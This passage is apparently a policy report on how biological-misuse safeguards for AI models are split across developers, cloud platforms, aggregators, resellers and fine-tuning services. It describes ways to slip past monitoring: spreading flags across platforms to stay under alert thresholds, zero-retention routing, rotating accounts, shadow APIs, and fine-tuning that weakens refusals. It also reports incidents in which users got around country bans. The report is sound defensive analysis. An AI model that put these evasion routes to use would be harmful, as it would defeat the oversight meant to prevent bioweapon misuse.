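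Anthropic also gets an alert, but without the text it has little information to judge the alert by. A category such as "biological" could describe a vaccine project or an attack. Anthropic has a contractual right to ask the customer for information, but the founder would write the answer. Anthropic's September announcement sets no deadline for reviewing a flag and no penalty for a customer who dismisses every flag as a false alarm.

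The safety of this arrangement therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic admits. Large banks with trained security teams can fairly safely be trusted to handle their own alerts, and they dominate the list of customers Anthropic consulted. Small biology companies are harder to trust with theirs, so it would be worth sending their flagged biology transcripts to an independent reviewer they have approved, an option Anthropic's announcement does not include.

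Anthropic promises "complete privacy" on its launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, but software that looks for misuse has to decrypt and read the text somewhere. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* made this point about both companies' plans before the beta opened, and added that neither had published an independent audit.

### OpenAI's models on three routes

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its own API for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and replies. Approved customers can have their text left out of the logs.

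On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which resembles EFS (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*). The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys, while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

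OpenAI explains who acts on an alert more clearly than Anthropic did in its September announcement. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to take enforcement action, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to send it the relevant text. The customer has a reason to cooperate because it could lose access if it doesn't respond. The drawback is that OpenAI may have to suspend a legitimate laboratory based only on a label.

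By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a model's ZDR eligibility from a customer. It may then keep that customer's flagged text and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI gives the customer advance written notice. This is fair to honest companies, but it also means that a customer misusing the model has time to leave.

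Azure has separate rules for OpenAI's models, which belong to a group Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models. Filters check each exchange as it happens and store nothing. According to a Microsoft blog post, a separate abuse-monitoring system may save a sample of prompts and replies for human review if it detects a possible violation. Microsoft can suspend a customer that does not deal with the problem.

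Microsoft lets customers with sensitive data apply to turn off storage and human review. In a July 2025 version of its documentation, it warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers. The same warning probably applies to EFS and Private Safety Processing when nobody reads the flagged text. By April 2026, Microsoft had added that some advanced models might have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

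Sellers of the same GPT model can therefore keep different records of its use. By default, OpenAI may log the text of any request, AWS keeps what a classifier flags, and Microsoft may keep only a sample of what is flagged. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to compare sellers.

### Google's two roles

Google Cloud sells Claude as a partner model and Gemini as Google's own. For covered Claude models, customers must enable retention, and the retained text stays in Google Cloud. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whether Google's staff or an automated system reviews it. Customers in the EFS beta can store their logs in Google Cloud Storage, and Google runs Anthropic's scanning software.

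Google trains Gemini, runs it and holds the cloud customer's account. It does not need another developer's permission to repair a classifier, and no confidentiality clause between companies keeps the text from the people who know the model best. Google is therefore better placed to monitor Gemini than AWS is to monitor Claude, although how well it does so depends on its own rules and staff. Anthropic's covered-model rule does not apply to Gemini.

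### Biology access for vetted users

Trusted access on a cloud platform requires cooperation between companies, because the developer decides who qualifies and whoever runs the classifier has to apply the exemption to the right account.

Cloud platforms can offer restricted models, as Bedrock did with Mythos 5 at its June launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that its successor, Mythos 5.1, was limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. A life sciences partner could therefore plausibly use Mythos through Bedrock, but this is not evidence that one has done so with biological safeguards relaxed. A partner approved for security work would presumably not need them relaxed.

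Bedrock already has a process for granting such exceptions. AWS decides whether to allow zero data retention for each account and model in coordination with the developer, and Anthropic manages eligibility for Claude. Once approved, a customer can turn on zero retention for that model, but only on the approved account. AWS could presumably handle an exemption from a biology classifier in the same way.

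Combining the two exemptions would be risky. A laboratory with relaxed classifiers and zero retention would get answers that other customers cannot, and would leave no record for anyone to check. A developer could reasonably relax the classifiers only for laboratories that keep their prompts and answers, at least in their own storage.

### Who does what on each platform

The table compares these arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference from who runs the model, and "unstated" means the documentation discussed above does not settle the point.

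| Platform and model | Who runs the classifiers | Who stores text for safety checks | Who reviews flags | Who knows the customer | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS for abuse detection; unstated for Anthropic's own classifiers | AWS, all traffic | AWS | AWS; Anthropic through its usage form | AWS; Anthropic has the right under its terms |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | AWS | AWS, flagged traffic | AWS, by automated analysis | AWS | AWS |
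| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic; probably AWS |
| Google's Agent Platform, Claude covered models | Probably Google | Google | Unstated | Google | Probably Google |
| Google's Agent Platform, Gemini | Probably Google | Probably Google, if anyone | Probably Google | Google | Probably Google |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude covered models | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Microsoft | Probably both |
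| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft, a sample of flagged traffic | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Cloud platforms in the EFS beta | Cloud company, using Anthropic's software for offline scans | Customer | Customer | Cloud company and Anthropic | Same as without EFS |

Most of these entries come from the companies' own descriptions, which cannot show that a safeguard is working. AWS's phrase "potential human review", for example, would be accurate even if AWS reviewed no conversations. The documentation gives no figures for flags, reviews or suspensions, and AWS does not mention biological weapons in its account of abuse detection. A safeguard can also be off without anyone noticing, as happened for almost a year with Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractors' platforms.

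AWS could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing how many biology flags it receives and how long it takes to review them. Outside testers could send the same prompts to Claude on every platform and compare what gets blocked. That would test the real-time classifiers but not the offline monitoring, because a tester cannot observe a review that happens days later.

### Twelve flags on four platforms

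Separate logs would leave a gap even if every platform did exactly what it promised. In a hypothetical example, each platform raises an alert when a user collects five biology flags within 30 days. One person with accounts on Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own API could collect three flags on each, twelve in total, without triggering an alert.

The person has 12 flags in a month but only three on each of the four platforms, so no platform reaches the five-flag threshold for an alert. A pooled log would have raised an alert at the fifth flag. With separate logs, the person could collect four flags on each platform, 16 in all, without triggering an alert.

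Lowering the threshold to three would catch this person, but it would also catch honest researchers. If 1,000 virologists each get three or four flags a month on a single platform, the change would create 1,000 false alerts a month there. Reviewers would have less time for each alert and might start to dismiss them by habit.

Anthropic could close part of the gap alone. If it holds the logs from both Foundry and its own API, it has six of the 12 flags and could combine them and raise an alert. It would first have to recognise that two accounts belong to the same person, who may have used different names and payment cards.

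The companies could also share counts of flags without sharing any text. AWS's early June documentation allowed something close to this, letting AWS pass classifier figures to developers. The early November version no longer mentions the practice but does not rule it out. To share counts, the companies would still need a common identifier for each user, and a false match could get an innocent researcher suspended from four platforms at once.

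EFS could divide the record further because each customer keeps a separate log. Someone with credentials stolen from ten companies could collect four flags at each, or 40 in total, without triggering an alert under the rule in this example. Anthropic receives some monitoring data from every customer, so it could add up the flags if that data includes those below the threshold, but not if it receives only finished alerts.

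## What aggregators and application builders see and pass on

Someone can hide suspicious requests by spreading them across accounts on several cloud platforms. An aggregator's customer can also hide them among other customers' requests, because requests from thousands of people reach the developer through the aggregator's single account. The developer may be able to read every request, but it can't tell which ones came from the same person unless the aggregator sends something that distinguishes its users.

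Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a visibility and control gap in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Each company in a chain typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, and usually nobody can observe how all the parts work together.

### What OpenRouter checks and keeps

OpenRouter is an American aggregator that documents its service in unusual detail. Its *Terms of Service*, updated in August 2026, require customers to follow the terms of every model they use and to make their own users and customers do the same. This duty to pass terms on is more explicit than in Anthropic's commercial terms. However, customers have to find and read each model's terms themselves, and OpenRouter warns that some of its links to those terms may be missing or out of date.

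OpenRouter may screen or block any input but accepts no obligation to do so. Its terms mention automated screening for child sexual abuse material and malware, but not biology. OpenRouter told customers in its privacy documentation that it would screen every request for child sexual abuse material from 27 October 2026, including requests under zero data retention.

An aggregator that can inspect every request for child sexual abuse material could in principle run a biological classifier at the same point. This would be harder to do well, because a biology classifier has to tell vaccine research from weapons work, while software can find known abuse images by comparing files with a list. OpenRouter also has a legal reason to treat the two differently, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Its terms cite that law but no similar duty for biological content.

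OpenRouter may suspend a customer's access to a model at the model developer's request, and the customer then has to resolve the matter with the developer. This works only if the developer can tell OpenRouter which customer it means.

By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or replies, except for requests to some hosts. Customers can turn on storage for their own use, or let OpenRouter use their text in return for a 1% discount. OpenRouter always keeps metadata, such as the length of each request and how long the reply took. If a developer brought it a flagged request, OpenRouter could probably find the account that sent it, but would usually not have the text of the account's other requests.

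Unlike any single developer, OpenRouter can see the same account using GPT, Claude and Gemini. It could count the policy errors from all three and notice a customer who switches models after each block. Its terms do not commit it to doing this.

### Zero-retention routing and customers' own keys

Several hosts may offer the same model through OpenRouter, and their rules on storing text can differ. OpenRouter records each host's data policy for each model. When a customer asks for zero data retention (ZDR), OpenRouter sends the request only to hosts whose policy for that model qualifies. The customer can require ZDR for a whole account, a group of models or a single request. The setting on a single request can only tighten the account's rules.

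OpenRouter has loosened its definition of zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026, its *Zero Data Retention* defined ZDR as a provider not storing data "for any period of time". By November, the definition was no routine storage, with an exception for child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter had also added a category called Safety Retention for services that may keep text from any request, but only to prevent abuse. Ordinary accounts that ask for ZDR allow these services unless they opt out, while enterprise accounts exclude them by default.

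Google is one reason for the new category. According to OpenRouter, Google has required Safety Retention for its own models on Google Cloud's Agent Platform since 18 October 2026. Google stores nothing by default but may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them.

ZDR routing protects customers' privacy, but it also lets someone send each sensitive question to a host that keeps no record of it. This mainly defeats offline monitoring, since real-time classifiers can still flag a prompt under full ZDR, as OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* points out. Models whose developers require retention, such as Claude Fable 5.1, are also probably unavailable to customers who use ZDR routing.

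Customers can also bring their own key, a credential for an account they hold with a developer or cloud platform. According to OpenRouter's *BYOK*, OpenRouter then sends their requests under that key, and their own account determines their usage limits and costs. This makes enforcement simpler, because the developer or cloud company has a direct customer to question and can suspend that customer without affecting OpenRouter's other users. If the customer runs an app, however, its end users remain just as hard to tell apart.

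By default, OpenRouter applies the same ZDR rules to these keys as to its own accounts. A customer whose own contract includes ZDR can declare this, and OpenRouter will then send ZDR requests through the key. OpenRouter does not check such declarations for private endpoints, which are models that customers run in their own cloud accounts. A false declaration would not help an attacker much, because it changes where OpenRouter sends a request but not what the host stores.

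### How a safety identifier works

OpenAI mainly addresses the shared-account problem with the safety identifier, a short string that an application attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. The application should use the same string for the same person every time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string that is hard to reverse. If someone has not logged in, the builder can send a session identifier.

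According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may first use the identifier to delay a user's reply while it runs additional checks, and cancel the reply if the checks fail. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks the identifier, and later requests carrying it return an error. OpenAI names risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for restricting an identifier.

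OpenAI can also act against the whole organisation. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Identifiers make this less likely, but repeated violations by a builder's users can still lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organisation.

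Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that sends no user identifiers may temporarily lose access for all its users. If it sends an identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's biology rules appear to work in much the same way, although they do not set out the two cases side by side.

A builder therefore has a good reason to send identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. In an older post on OpenAI's forum, *API Policy Violation Warning*, the builder of an app with thousands of users feared losing the app's fine-tuned models after a policy warning. Another member suggested sending the user field, which safety identifiers have since replaced.

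OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a virologist blocked by mistake may need a new one from the app. To OpenAI, this would look the same as an attacker returning under a new name. OpenAI asks builders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It recommends having users log in and, for greater assurance, provide a credit card or identity document.

Anthropic has an optional equivalent. According to its *API safeguards tools*, builders can pass on hashed user IDs, which let the company pinpoint violations more precisely. Anthropic also advises builders to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. OpenAI's documentation is more specific about what happens to a user after a flag.

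It is less clear whether Google has a field for safety identifiers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs an aggregator called AI Gateway that forwards these identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and models served by Meta as receiving them, but not Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. This is only weak evidence that Google and xAI have no such field, since they may have one that Vercel doesn't support.

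Vercel forwards the identifier even when a cloud platform serves the model. It does this for Claude on Bedrock and Google's platform, and for GPT on Bedrock and Azure. A cloud company may therefore be able to tell an app's users apart, but Vercel does not explain what the cloud companies do with the identifier.

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, OpenRouter never forwards the user identifier an app supplies in its original form, but includes it in a hashed identity that it sends upstream. If the app supplies no identifier, all its users share one identity tied to the app's OpenRouter account. One user's misuse can then get the whole app blocked, though not necessarily OpenRouter's other customers.

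### One user among 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people use one developer's models through an aggregator, and each sends ten requests a day. The developer's biological classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, so it produces about 1,000 false flags a day. One user seeking help with a weapon triggers 20 more flags through an app that has 2,000 users and buys its access from the aggregator.

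The developer's options depend on what the aggregator and the app send.

| What the developer receives | Flags it sees each day | People a block would affect | How the attacker could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | About 1,020 under the aggregator's account | 100,000 | Use another aggregator |
| One identifier per aggregator customer | About 40 under the app's identity | 2,000 | Use another app or buy access directly |
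| One identifier per end user | 20 under one person's identity | 1 | Open a new account with the app |

Without an identifier, the 20 flags are easy to miss, because the daily number of false flags would vary by more than 20 through chance alone. The developer can still block each flagged request as it arrives. It can also ask the aggregator to trace the requests, which might work well if the aggregator replies quickly. But suspending the aggregator's account would cut off 99,999 innocent people.

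An identifier for the app narrows the search to its 2,000 users. The developer would expect about 20 false flags from that group but sees 40 flags in total. That is suspicious, but the app might be popular with biologists. The developer would probably have to warn the builder and wait for an explanation.

An identifier for each end user makes the attacker stand out. The average innocent user triggers one false flag every 100 days, while the attacker triggers 20 flags in a day. The developer can block that person without affecting the app's other 1,999 users.

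In practice, flags would be less evenly spread. If 1,000 biologists caused all the false flags, each would trigger about one a day. An attacker who slowed down to one flag a day would look like another biologist to anyone who had only the identifier. Telling them apart would require examining their questions, either in stored text or with a system that can analyse the questions without revealing them.

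A blocked user can also come back cheaply. OpenRouter, for example, may ask a new customer for little more than an email address, sells credits from $5 and accepts cryptocurrency. If a developer blocked each identity after five flags, someone making 100 flagged attempts would need 20 accounts and at least $100 of credits, most of which they could spend on the attempts. OpenRouter forbids opening multiple accounts to get around limits, but it can enforce this only if it notices that the accounts belong to one person.

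### Objections to passing identity upstream

As the example shows, developers have strong reason to want identifiers, which let them act sooner and harm fewer innocent people. Identifiers are also compatible with ZDR. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules let it restrict a single identifier even when the customer has ZDR. A developer could presumably do the same for biology by counting flags for each identifier without recording what the person asked.

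An intermediary could object that hashing an email address does not really make it anonymous, because the same address gives the same result whenever two companies use the same hashing method. A developer that knows a person's email address from its own chat app could hash it and look for a match among the identifiers it receives. A builder can prevent this by using a random identifier or by adding a secret to the address before hashing it. OpenRouter's extra step should also make matching harder.

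The commercial objection to sharing user identifiers is harder to answer, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own apps, which compete with some of the apps that buy their models. A stable identifier for each user would let them estimate how many people use a competitor's app and how often they return, even without names. A builder could hide this by changing everyone's identifier each month, but a blocked user would then also get a new identifier and could regain access. A binding promise to use identifiers only to detect abuse would probably work better.

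Letting developers match users across apps involves a similar trade-off. It would expose attackers who move from one app to another, but it would also let a developer build a profile of an ordinary person who uses a medical app and a legal one. Using a different identifier for the same user in each app protects that person, but it also prevents developers from linking an attacker's activity across apps.

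Developers also have to trust the builder to identify users consistently. A malicious or careless builder could send a new random identifier with every request, so that no identifier ever had more than one flag. OpenRouter tells customers not to do this, but it would be hard to detect in an app that has many occasional users. Developers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring whole accounts as well.

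For ordinary models, these drawbacks may be a reason to let the builder decide whether to send a user identifier. The case for requiring one is stronger for models with heightened biological safeguards, provided that the identifier is random and the developer uses it only for safety. The builder would still know who the user was, and the developer could ask the builder to investigate.

### Resellers that may serve a different model

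A safety identifier does not help if the customer is not using the advertised model. OpenRouter and Vercel openly act as intermediaries, but there is also a large market in what researchers call shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer well-known models at lower prices and without regional restrictions.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic audit of these services. The researchers identified 17 widely used ones, which had supplied models for 187 academic papers by December 2025. They compared shadow APIs with the official ones. Their methods included model fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its answers, and examining the metadata that came with the answers.

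For some of the services the researchers audited, the fingerprints were consistent with the seller having substituted another model. The researchers also found broader inconsistencies in behaviour and metadata. This is good evidence that substitution happens, but it does not show how common it is across the market or whether authorised aggregators do it.

When a seller advertises a frontier model but supplies a weaker one, a would-be attacker gets less capable help, but the substitute may have no biological classifier. If the seller supplies the real model through its own account, the developer's classifiers can still act on each request, but the developer sees the seller as its customer, not the person sending the requests.

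A shadow API that substitutes another company's model can also distort safety research. Someone who tested a model's refusals through it could blame the developer for the other model's behavior, or credit the developer with safeguards it did not build.

No published audit appears to cover biological safeguards on shadow APIs or authorised aggregators. A useful audit would extend the comparison of cloud platforms to these intermediaries. It would also test whether repeated flags lead to a block, and whether the block affects one end user or everyone who shares the account.

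Testers would need OpenRouter's permission first. They have to describe their research, their timeline, and the models and techniques they plan to use, and approval generally takes five business days. Testing without approval can lead to a ban from the whole platform. The requirement is reasonable, since an unannounced tester looks much like an attacker. But OpenRouter also uses the approval process to coordinate with providers so that they do not flag the tester's account. An approved audit could therefore measure which answers get through, but might not show what happens to a user who keeps asking.

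## What happens to safeguards when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can alter the refusal behavior a model learned in training. It does not change the safeguards that run outside the model, but they cover a tuned copy only if the host applies them to it.

### How a tuning service works

A customer who tunes a closed model through its developer or a cloud platform does not receive the weights. Suppose the builder of the exam-revision app wants answers in the style of a marking scheme. The builder uploads sample questions with the answers it wants, and the host trains a copy of the model on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The app then sends its requests to the tuned copy, which stays on the host's servers.

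A host can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on instead of retraining the whole model. Microsoft does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, and a grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million of them. LoRA keeps that grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, for example 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, then adds their product to the original. The host then trains only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original grid, which makes tuning much cheaper.

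In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's answers, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and the host adjusts it towards those that scored well. Because the customer doesn't have to write any answers, the host has to examine the grader as well as the prompts to know what the customer is teaching the model.

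### Which models customers can tune

The newest closed models are mostly unavailable for tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new work but lists only GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family for tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024, more than a year before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* adds two models with published weights.

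| Platform | Closed models | Models with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, December 2026 | GPT-4.1 family and GPT-4o, for existing customers | None listed |
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini; GPT-5 with approval | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Amazon Bedrock, 2026 | Amazon's Nova and Titan models, Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B |

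GPT-5 is the clearest exception. When OpenAI launched the model in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as "High capability" in biology, as it had ChatGPT agent. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview, though customers still need approval. Customers Microsoft selects have therefore been able to fine-tune at least one model with heightened biological safeguards. Microsoft does not explain in its announcement how it selects them, so the approval could be a safety check or a way to ration computing power.

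Microsoft's May list includes no Claude or Grok models. Google Cloud has offered tuning for some Gemini models. Google both develops and hosts these models, so it could run every check on a tuned copy itself, but that doesn't show which checks it runs.

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned copy of it on 14 January 2027.

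Microsoft is letting existing customers continue to fine-tune two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft Foundry blog). It had already promised to keep running fine-tuned copies after it retires the original models. Microsoft will therefore need to maintain safeguards for some models that their developer no longer serves.

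### Tuning can weaken refusals by accident

A customer can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several experiments in which this happened. In one, Lyu and colleagues tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on grade-school maths problems and found that this compromised its safety training. Li and colleagues saw similar results in four small models after tuning them on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. A likely reason is that the weights that produce refusals also produce the model's other responses, so training on examples without refusals can change them.

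Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, also found that fine-tuning could compromise the guardrails of a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one other model. It argued that a closed model that customers can fine-tune through an API is much closer in risk to an open model than to an ordinary closed one. That conclusion is fair if refusals are the main safeguard, but too pessimistic if the host also runs good classifiers. A host can block an answer, suspend the customer or delete the copy, which nobody can do when the model runs on the customer's own machine.

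The laboratory results give good reason to think that fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, but they are weak evidence about deployed services because researchers who tune an open model on their own computers test it without a host's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. A general safety score also may not show whether the model would help with a pathogen. The GPT-3.5 result better reflects a real service, but that model is several generations old and far less capable than current ones.

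A more useful test would be to fine-tune a model on a cloud platform with harmless data, then send SecureBio's 542 biology prompts to both the original and the tuned copy. On Azure, the tester could often tell whether the filter or the model had stopped a request, because Microsoft returns an error naming the category when a filter blocks a request, while a model's refusal arrives as an ordinary reply. If the filter blocked the dangerous prompts that the tuned copy no longer refused, the tuning would have done little practical damage.

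### When a classifier still works

A real-time classifier works separately from the model's own refusals, so it can block a dangerous answer even from a fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses at all. This requires the host to send the copy's traffic through the classifier, and the text must resemble what the classifier was trained to recognise. A copy that writes in an unusual style might be harder to screen.

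Apart from any effect on refusals, a modifier can increase risk by making a model more capable, even for a legitimate purpose, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They add that the original developer is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification, while the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to identify them.

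Suppose a vaccine company fine-tunes GPT-5 on years of its own laboratory records. The tuned model may become better at virology, as intended, but a biology classifier might block many of the answers the company needs. The company would then have good reason to ask for an exemption from the classifier. If the host granted one without testing the tuned model, the company could have a more capable model with weaker refusals and no classifier.

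It would also be safer to require approval for both the tuned copy and the account before granting an exemption. Microsoft lets customers move saved versions of a tuned model, called checkpoints, between Azure subscriptions. If Microsoft attached the exemption to the copy alone, a customer could move the exempt copy to an account that nobody had vetted for biology.

### Who may tune and what they may teach

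A host's first control is choosing its customers. The clearest example is Microsoft, which has an approval process for GPT-5 and describes access as invitation-only. OpenAI now limits its tuning service to customers who have used it recently, but recent use is little evidence of whether a customer can be trusted with biology. In the EU, a customer that uses enough computing power to tune a model may also take on its own legal duties.

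Within each customer's organisation, an ordinary user of Microsoft Foundry can train a model, but only an owner can deploy it. This could stop an employee from deploying an unsafe model if the owner checks it first. It doesn't protect against a malicious owner, and customers can create a role that has both permissions.

A host can also screen the training data. According to a 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covered GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Microsoft checked the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training. If it found too much harmful content, the job failed and the customer learned which categories were responsible. None of these categories covers biological weapons. Instructions for growing a pathogen may contain no violent language, so a filter for violence could easily miss them.

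OpenAI appears to screen training data as well. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the service had rejected files as unsafe even though they contained nothing forbidden. Another objected that a dataset they had spent time and money on was blocked a month later. These complaints don't show whether the screening covers biology.

Even a good screen of the training data would miss accidental damage to safeguards, because that damage can come from benign files that the screen should pass, such as a set of grade-school maths problems. Hosts therefore need to test the tuned model as well.

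### Tests before the copy goes into use

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories before a customer can deploy it. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. No category names biological weapons. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illegal acts and could include questions about weapons, but OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift".

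A model can pass a broad test category despite failing on a narrow topic within it. For example, the illicit category might contain 200 test prompts, five of them about pathogens, and a model might pass if it fails no more than 5% of the total. A copy that gave dangerous answers to all five pathogen prompts but handled the other 195 properly would then pass, with a failure rate of 2.5%. OpenAI does not give the real numbers in its tuning guide. A separate biology category with its own threshold would remove the problem.

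Microsoft's 2025 procedure was similar. Microsoft simulated conversations with the tuned model, measured harmful replies in the same four categories it used for training data, and refused to deploy the model if it failed thresholds that customers could not change. Microsoft recorded only whether the model passed, which protected customers' privacy but would make it hard to investigate why a dangerous model had passed.

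By May 2026, Microsoft also ran safety evaluations when a customer paused a fine-tuning job on an OpenAI model, and let the customer deploy the resulting checkpoint only after those evaluations. Customers can fine-tune an already tuned OpenAI model again, and a model that passed earlier tests could fail after further training, so a host needs to repeat its tests after every round.

AWS tested fine-tuned models on Bedrock too. In early June 2026, it warned customers that it might bill them for a failed tuning job if automated tests found that the model's responses broke the developer's licence terms or policies. AWS did not list the prompts, the thresholds or any biological category. The tests could vary a good deal in strength between models because they depend on each developer's terms, and Mistral's terms on Bedrock, for example, contain no list of forbidden uses.

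### Classifiers while the copy is in use

From April to early June 2026, AWS told customers that its use of classifiers on Bedrock "may include models that are fine-tuned using Amazon Bedrock's model customization". Under this wording, AWS could screen fine-tuned models but did not commit to doing so. It could have screened every request, a sample or none, and customers would have had no way to tell.

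The same passage left open what would happen after a classifier flagged content. AWS mentioned blocking only for child sexual abuse material. If AWS did screen a fine-tuned copy, a dangerous biology answer could therefore have reached the user before anyone acted on the flag.

By early November, AWS had changed the wording, at least in the documentation for its European cloud. That version does not mention tuned models or failed tuning jobs. It says more generally that Bedrock may use automated systems to detect violations, which could cover a tuned copy but is no firmer than the earlier commitment.

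If Anthropic supplies a biological classifier for Claude on Bedrock, AWS would also have to connect it to any fine-tuned copy. This matters little for Claude 3 Haiku, which is old and comparatively weak, but it would matter much more if Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune a model such as Fable.

Microsoft's default filters on Azure, which customers can configure, cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted material and attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt. The default list does not include a biological classifier, though a separate one may protect GPT-5. Microsoft stated in an older description of its AI services that it ran models on its own servers, with no connection to their developers during use. If that is still true for fine-tuned GPT-5, Microsoft would have to run any biological classifier itself, even if OpenAI designed it.

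OpenAI runs safety classifiers on its own API and hosts the fine-tuned copies of its models there, so it could screen their traffic without involving another company. The stakes are lower there because the models it still lets customers fine-tune came out before it first activated its heightened biological safeguards.

### Testing open models for the worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on any of these controls, because anyone can download the model and tune it privately. The developer has to estimate before release how dangerous the model could become.

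In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to be as capable as they could make it in biology. The tuned version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the gpt-oss weights.

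OpenAI later relied on the same study for gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss tuned to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says the earlier estimate still applies because the company added no biological data during tuning. This is sensible, since a model tuned to classify text should be no more dangerous than one tuned specifically for biology.

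The estimate is harder to apply to versions that other people tune, because OpenAI could test only the methods and data it had in 2025. Someone with better methods or private laboratory data might get further. Tuning has also become easier. In March 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) that customers could tune gpt-oss-120b on SageMaker, another AWS service, without managing any computers.

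AWS also exempts ordinary gpt-oss models on Bedrock from the retention of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's closed models. If the exemption extends to tuned copies, AWS would have less evidence for investigating a copy that behaved dangerously. Retention would catch careless users, but a determined attacker could avoid it by downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere.

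## What reported incidents show about gaps in the chain

The most detailed public accounts of biological misuse through intermediaries come from Anthropic, and they draw on account records and conversations that only Anthropic can read. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it can describe only the misuse it noticed. A cloud company or aggregator that overlooked an attempt would also have nothing to report. The cases are therefore good evidence of how particular safeguards held or failed, but not of how often people try to get past them.

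### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude for research that could support a biological weapon. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It does not name the institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on using Claude from certain countries.

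The first incident began in May 2026, when a biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and escape immunity. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help people develop vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work combined this virus with a military institute.

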